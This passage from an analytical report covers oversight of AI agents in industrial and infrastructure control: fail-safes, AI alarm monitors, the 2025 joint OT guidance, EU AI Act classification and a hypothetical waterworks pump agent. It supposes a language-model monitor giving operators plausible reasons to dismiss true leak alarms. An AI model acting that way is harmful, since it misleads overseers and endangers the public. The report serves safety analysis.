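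The filter can also stop without anyone noticing, as FirstEnergy's did. An inexpensive remedy is a separate device that sends a harmless test event through the system every ten minutes and sounds its own alarm if the event doesn't appear on the operator's screen. In 2003 such a device would have exposed the failure by about 14:25, some 40 minutes before the first major line tripped for good. The test has to cover the whole path to the screen. FirstEnergy's startup checks correctly confirmed that the programs were running, but did not show whether alarms were reaching the operators.

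Random sampling can also check the filter. If a reviewer samples 960 unflagged decisions in a day and finds nothing wrong, the rate of missed faults is below about 3/960, or 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, which still allows for as many as 450 bad decisions a day. After 30 days with the same result, the limit falls to about 15 a day, provided that the agents and the filter haven't changed and the reviewer recognises every fault.

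### Letting an AI monitor decide what people see

An AI monitor can examine all 144,000 decisions without getting bored. It might also combine clues that people in separate rooms failed to put together in 2003. But as with any alarm, most of its flags will be false if harmful decisions are rare enough. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of harmful decisions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. It then produces about 1,440 false flags a day, 50 per cent more than one person can review. If one decision a day is harmful, roughly one flag in 1,600 is correct. If it wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of harmless decisions, it produces about 144 false flags a day, which one person can review in 72 minutes, and about one flag in 160 is correct. The reviewer will still spend most of that time approving harmless actions and may come to expect them.

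If the monitor uses the same gauge as the agent or learned from the same records, it can also make the same mistakes, as BCOOLER's ten networks did.

A greater danger comes from monitors that interpret alarms and decide which ones people need to see. At Enbridge, an expert interpreted the software's alarms for the people who could stop the pumps, and gave them a plausible reason to dismiss each true alarm. A language model in that role could do the same, faster and on every shift. The NTSB recommends training control-room staff as teams, partly so that operators learn to challenge a colleague's mistaken judgment. This training would probably help operators challenge each other, but it's less clear that they would challenge fluent software that is usually right.

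It seems safer to let a monitor add warnings, group them and suggest causes, but not cancel an alarm on a serious hazard. Operators should be able to see the original readings beside the monitor's explanation. Because the monitor can't cancel these alarms, some false ones will remain, and the plant has to keep their number small.

For the worst hazards, a fixed rule can require equipment to stop whatever the explanation for the warning signs. Enbridge's ten-minute limit was a good rule, but the staff had become used to exceeding it, and a shift leader could use a draft document to justify doing so. An interlock could have enforced the limit by stopping the pumps when the pressure failed to recover in time. Restarting them could then have required someone to inspect the line near Marshall. Such a rule would cause many costly delays on a pipeline with frequent false alarms, but few on Line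 6B, where leak alarms were rare.

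## The 2025 joint guidance on AI in operational technology, and EU law

Enbridge's ten-minute limit was a company rule, and a shift leader set it aside on the basis of a draft document. Governments have started to set their own expectations for AI in such plants. On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published non-binding joint advice on AI in operational technology (OT). Two EU laws, the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, could also cover a learning agent in a plant, but their relevant parts did not yet apply as of early December 2026.

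### The four principles

CISA and ASD's ACSC led work on the joint guidance, with agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. It focuses on machine learning, language models and AI agents. The agencies ask operators to understand how AI fails, keep staff able to work without it, check that AI suits the job, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and fail-safes.

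Checking that AI suits the job includes asking whether an established method would work. The Yokkaichi plant's operators could have answered this well, because they had already tried conventional automation on the column. A learned voltage controller for Spain would have been harder to justify, because a fixed rule in the wind and solar farms seems to provide most of what the grid needed.

The agencies illustrate such an assessment with a hypothetical company that wants 30 days' warning of generator failures and 25 per cent less downtime. The company caps the extra data traffic at 80 per cent of the network's bandwidth. A later example, on monitoring, also describes a predictive maintenance system, which has read-only access to plant data. Neither system moves equipment, so the agencies give the most detail about the kind of AI that can do the least direct harm.

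### What the agencies advise inside a plant

The agencies prefer that the plant push data out to an AI system, so that the system has no standing access into the plant. This, like a one-way link, suits an agent that only advises, but not Google's 2018 cooling system, which sends its actions back from the cloud. Yokogawa usually avoids the problem by running the model on a station inside the plant.

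Operators should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for example when the AI performs too poorly. The agencies suggest no numbers, which is reasonable because the right threshold depends on the hazard. The hotel agent loses control once 60 per cent of its measurements are violations, while BCOOLER loses control after a single breach if it is large enough. But the agencies treat "traditional automation or manual" control as alternatives without saying when manual control is good enough. Few companies in the SANS survey were confident that they could run by hand for long.

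Logs should record the AI's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity that only it uses. If an agent used an operator's account, an investigator couldn't tell whether the operator or the agent had sent a command. A separate identity solves this at the agent's end, but not on old equipment that doesn't record senders.

Some equipment now comes with AI built in, so a plant could acquire a learned component when it buys a replacement part. The agencies tell operators to ask vendors what AI a product contains, where the model runs and whether it works without a constant internet connection. Contracts should let the operator switch AI features off. Vendors should also warn customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

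The right to switch off a feature is much less useful if the device works badly without it. Before accepting the device, a buyer could check how well it works with the AI disabled by running it that way for a day.

### Does the guidance forbid closed-loop control?

The agencies advise operators to "limit active control" by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays. Nobody approved individual actions at Yokkaichi after the handover, or at the BCOOLER sites, so on a strict reading the advice counts against both.

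The guidance limits closed-loop control but does not ban it. The agencies give separate advice for AI that directly influences control, which would be pointless if they had ruled such systems out. In its press release, NSA (2025) asks for a person in the loop for "critical decisions", which leaves room for AI to make routine decisions without approval. A company that uses closed-loop control should still be able to explain why it needs it.

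The agencies worry most that a problem in such a system can escalate before operators notice it. Where AI changes the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds, other sensors or changes of state to decide when a person steps in. For example, an agent might act without approval within a normal range but need it when two gauges give different readings or before starting another pump. Operators' time is much better spent on these decisions than on approving 288 routine actions a day.

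An intervention point still depends on the person having enough time:

time to notice + time to decide + time for the equipment to respond < time until harm

The fuel tank can meet this condition because its alarm leaves minutes to act, but the Iberian collapse could not in its last 84 seconds. If the condition isn't met, either a person has to approve the action beforehand or fixed logic has to stop it. The agencies call for fail-safe mechanisms in general terms but don't explain how to choose between these options.

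The plant also needs a default action while it waits for an answer. Keeping the last command is fine for a hotel room's cooling valve, but if the last command to a fuel tank's inlet valve was to open, keeping it could overfill the tank.

### Language models and "safety decisions"

The agencies are firmest about AI "such as LLMs", which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT because it can produce plausible but false information. They define safety as functional safety throughout, so the advice clearly covers a language model that decides whether to shut the tank's inlet in an emergency.

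It is less clear what else counts as a safety decision. A language model that proposes purity targets for a distillation column isn't obviously making one, even though bad targets pushed Rosenthal's simulated column against its limits. A harder case is a model that sorts alarms and tells operators that a leak alarm is false. The operators formally decide what to do, but the model may have determined their decision. The Enbridge analyst was in a similar position, with no authority over the pumps.

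A cautious company would apply the advice to any step where a language model can cancel or delay a protective action. The model could still read logbooks, search manuals and draft procedures, as long as someone checks the procedures.

### The AI Act's high-risk category

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for AI systems on those it classes as high-risk. A system can enter that class through the product-safety laws listed in Annex I or through the list of uses in Annex III. The Annex III list includes safety components used to run utilities (electricity, gas, heating and water), road traffic or critical digital infrastructure.

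The definition of a safety component is therefore crucial. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure can endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation or automation doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's commentary, points out that the second criterion can cover systems that at first seem unrelated to safety.

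The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) take a narrower view of infrastructure. AI counts as a safety component there only if it performs one of six safety functions, such as detecting dangerous conditions or triggering a safe stop. It must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, which excludes systems that only optimise cost or efficiency. Assessors should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. In addition, a national government must have identified the operator as a critical entity under a separate EU directive. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes these criteria as a "narrow gateway".

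The table applies the draft to installations like those in earlier sections, assuming they were in the EU and their operators were critical entities.

| Installation | In a listed sector? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Butadiene column, as at Yokkaichi | No | Outside Annex III |
| Natural-gas treatment, as at Fadhili | Yes | Outside if the agents only optimise and separate protection works |
| Data-centre cooling, as at Google | Yes | Outside as optimisation; an AI fire-alarm controller would be inside |
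| Crude-oil pipeline, like Line 6B | No, the gas category leaves out oil | Outside Annex III |
| District heating, as in the Polish attacks | Yes | Inside only if the AI has a protective task |

Some of these systems could still be high-risk through the product laws, for instance as part of pressure equipment. But most of the learning agents that now run industrial equipment would probably fall outside the infrastructure category.

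This is partly sensible, because an agent that saves steam is not a safety system. But such an agent can raise the risk indirectly, as the hypothetical agent that kept the fuel tank fuller did. It had no safety function, but it made overflows ten times as frequent. A backup reduces the harm from an agent's mistakes but doesn't cancel the effect of more frequent demands on it. TR 5469, the technical report on AI and functional safety, has a usage level for this situation.

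The Commission's examples are also hard to reconcile. Its six functions include detecting maintenance needs that could directly lead to harm if missed, but it excludes predictive maintenance for roads and gas pipelines from the category because other safeguards exist. It places anomaly detection in electricity grids both inside and outside the category. The included system supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability, while one of the excluded systems flags anomalies for a human operator to check. A control room could easily use one program for both.

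The Commission also places systems that forecast grid imbalances outside the category. It accepts that forecasting errors can affect grid stability, but sees no direct link between the system and potential harm. This reasoning looks weak after the Iberian blackout, where a chain of individually modest steps led to the harm.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and the Commission's interpretation could still change. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. The drafts date from May, before the July amendments, and the Commission promised final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance-software company.

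### What the oversight duty asks for, and when

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it in a safe state. They must also be able to remain aware that they may rely on it too much. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, so the article doesn't require a person to approve every action a controller takes.

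Article 26 requires the companies that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Operators can have trouble using their authority in practice even when they formally have it, as the telephone calls at Yokkaichi suggest. A company could comply more convincingly by telling operators that they need no permission to stop the agent and won't have to justify a mistaken stop.

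The 2026 amendments delayed these duties without changing their content. The duties for critical infrastructure were due to begin on 2 August 2026 and now begin on 2 December 2027.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its rules on learned safety components |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure |
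| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI under the Annex I product laws; latest date for new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

Other high-risk systems already in service when the duties begin remain exempt until their designs change significantly.

### Learned safety components in machines

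The Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, covers products such as presses, robots and motor-driven pumps. It requires an outside body, rather than the manufacturer alone, to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. The same rule applies to such systems when a manufacturer builds them into a machine.

This is stricter than the AI Act's treatment of infrastructure. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies, so the provider of a high-risk AI system for a waterworks assesses its own product. EU law could therefore require an outside assessor for a learned emergency stop on one pump but not for a learned safety monitor covering a whole city's water supply.

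The two laws also define a safety component differently. Under the AI Act, a component qualifies if it serves a safety function or if its failure would be dangerous. The Machinery Regulation requires both, and covers only components sold separately.

Until July 2026, a learned safety component in a machine could have faced the full requirements of both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. After the amendments, such components fall mainly under the Machinery Regulation, which EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes as the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The Commission must add requirements matching the AI Act's to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. For up to 19 months before then, outside assessors may have to judge learned components without those additions, although the regulation already has some relevant rules. For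 example, a machine whose control system has self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and must be correctable at all times.

### A retrained pump controller in a waterworks

Suppose a town's waterworks pumps drinking water through a long main to a storage tank. Every five minutes, a learning agent chooses the pump speeds to use cheap electricity while keeping enough water in the tank. The agent's policy is frozen between updates. Every three months, the vendor retrains it on recent data, tests it and installs the new version.

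The agent could cause harm slowly or quickly. The tank holds 1,000 cubic metres per metre of depth, and the town uses 500 cubic metres an hour. If the agent wrongly stops the pumps when the water is 3 metres deep, the level takes four hours to reach its 1-metre minimum, so an operator has plenty of time to notice and restart the pumps.

An abrupt stop also sends a pressure wave through the main. The size of the pressure change is about

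density × wave speed × change in water speed = 1,000 × 1,000 × 1 = 1,000,000 pascals

or 10 bar, if water moving at 1 metre a second comes to a sudden halt. The wave travels 2 kilometres and back in four seconds. It can burst a pipe, or draw dirty water in through leaks while the pressure is low. Only equipment that works without a person can prevent this, such as a fixed limit on how fast the pumps slow down.

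The joint guidance covers this agent. It has no legal force in the town, but the German and Dutch cybersecurity agencies helped write it, so a European waterworks has good reason to consult it. The operator should ask whether an ordinary timetable based on electricity prices would save nearly as much. If not, the agent can run in closed-loop mode, provided a conventional level controller serves as its fallback and each new version is tested away from the live plant. The operator might require approval only for unusual steps, such as stopping every pump at once. A person can handle the emptying tank but not the pressure wave, and the operator has to work this out alone because the guidance doesn't cover it.

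The AI Act's infrastructure category applies only if the waterworks is a critical entity. The vendor may not know the waterworks' status, because governments don't have to tell suppliers. The Commission says the waterworks can ask for a compliant product in its contract without revealing its status.

The agent's purpose is to save money, which counts against classifying it as high-risk. But under the amended Act, it counts towards that classification if the agent's failure could contaminate drinking water. The fixed limit on pump speed might still keep the agent out of the high-risk class, since the draft guidelines give weight to a backup that prevents the harm. The same software could then be high-risk in a waterworks without the limit but not in one with it. That gives waterworks a reason to install independent protection, though a vendor would find it awkward to sell one product under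 two classifications.

The Commission's examples leave it unclear whether the pump agent is high-risk. An AI pressure sensor for drinking water is high-risk, and so is a system that adjusts traffic lights in response to traffic. The traffic system resembles the pump agent because both directly control equipment and can cause harm through bad decisions. But a forecast that helps optimise an electricity grid is not high-risk, because other systems handle safety.

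If the agent was in service before 2 December 2027, it is exempt until its design changes significantly. The July amendments don't specify whether new parameters alone change the design. Retraining with the same inputs and limits probably doesn't, but letting the agent stop all the pumps for the first time probably does. That distinction would be easy to apply but a poor guide to risk, since a retrained network can behave very differently with the same structure. If the waterworks counts as a public authority, a high-risk agent has to comply by August 2030 anyway.

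The Act works better for high-risk agents installed later, because the provider can describe planned changes in its first assessment, and retraining within that plan doesn't require a new one. This resembles TR 5469's advice to plan for updates from the start. The plan would need to limit what the retrained policy may do as well as describe how the vendor trains it.

The Machinery Regulation probably requires no outside assessment as long as the agent only saves electricity. If the vendor replaced the fixed limit with a learned one that prevents pressure waves, the agent would have a safety function. An assessor would then have to decide whether a policy that engineers retrain every three months is "self-evolving", a term the regulation doesn't define. A policy that updated itself every night would clearly qualify. This one changes only when engineers retrain it, but the regulation also covers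 "partially" self-evolving behaviour, which might include it.

| Text | Most likely answer for the pump agent | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance | Closed-loop control is acceptable with limits and a fallback | How much time a person needs for an intervention point to count |
| AI Act | Not high-risk if separate protection prevents harm | Whether a dangerous malfunction is enough; whether retraining ends the exemption |
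| Machinery Regulation | No outside assessment | Whether offline retraining counts as self-evolving behaviour |

If the agent acquired a learned safety function, it could also fall under both laws. The amended AI Act specifies which assessment providers must follow when Annex III overlaps with the product laws in Section A of Annex I. But the same amendments moved machinery to Section B, which that rule doesn't mention.

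### Criticisms and replies

The agencies state that every action in their guidance is voluntary. Companies can ignore it, and those willing to follow it will find few measurable requirements. However, the guidance was available two years before the EU's infrastructure duties begin, and buyers can make much of it binding by contract. For example, a waterworks can refuse to buy a pump controller whose AI it can't switch off, though a small one may lack the bargaining power.

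BP and several companies that sell network equipment or security products contributed to the guidance. Their experience is useful, and the agencies disclaim any endorsement, but these companies could profit from advice to monitor more. They wouldn't obviously profit from the advice to have fallbacks and try simpler methods first.

The shortage of suitable standards is a more serious problem. The agencies acknowledge that international AI standards mostly address office computing. The three standards they recommend, from the European standards body ETSI, cover AI security, so they help against someone who tampers with a model but less against a model that wrongly stops a pump. Functional-safety standards deal with that kind of harm but are only beginning to cover learned components.

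EU companies face a similar gap. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the AI Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

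Businesses objected to the cost of complying under these conditions. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that stakeholders including more than 110 EU-based businesses lobbied for a two-year pause. The European Parliament and Council accepted that the burden was heavier than expected, partly because the standards were late, and granted the 16-month delay. It is hard to justify making a waterworks pay for compliance before there is agreement on what compliance involves.

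But the delay also increases the number of exempt systems. If a privately owned waterworks installs an agent in November 2027 and keeps it for 15 years, the agent could run until 2042 without meeting the high-risk duties. The exemption may also discourage improvements. Adding a second level gauge to the agent's inputs would make it safer, but the company might hesitate if its lawyers thought this was a significant change in design. Regulators could fix much of this problem by stating that changes made only to reduce risk don't end the exemption.

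### Grades of autonomy

Many proposals for AI in infrastructure increase an agent's freedom in steps. The joint guidance separates passive systems, whose recommendations can go through the plant's usual process for approving changes, from active systems, which influence control directly. Japan's plant-safety guidelines and Adelard's nuclear study make similar distinctions. ADMITBench, the test for language-model advice, adds an intermediate level, where the agent proposes an action for a person to approve.

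The main argument for steps is that each one produces evidence for the next. During six months of advice at Yokkaichi, engineers saw how the column responded to the agent's choices, and Google kept its cooling agent within a narrow range that it planned to widen. Steps also let operators who distrust a new version put it back in advisory mode, instead of having to choose between giving it full control and none.

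However, the amount of human approval is a poor measure of risk. An advisory model that wrongly dismisses leak alarms could do more damage than a closed-loop agent that controls two valves and has an independent trip. Approval also provides little protection if a tired operator accepts everything. It would be better to grade an agent by the worst harm its permitted actions could cause, and by whether fixed protection or a person could prevent that harm in time. The pump agent could then choose speeds freely within the fixed limit but would need approval to stop all the pumps.

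Moving an agent down a grade should be easier than moving it up, as it was for BCOOLER. Retraining makes this harder to arrange. The vendor replaces the pump agent every three months, so if each new version had to spend six months in advisory mode, none would reach closed-loop control. A two-week trial would take about 15 per cent of each three-month cycle, which seems acceptable for routine updates. The trial should be longer when the agent gets new inputs or wider limits. An agent that retrains every night can't have a two-week trial of each version, so it would have to stay at a grade where a bad version can do little harm before morning.
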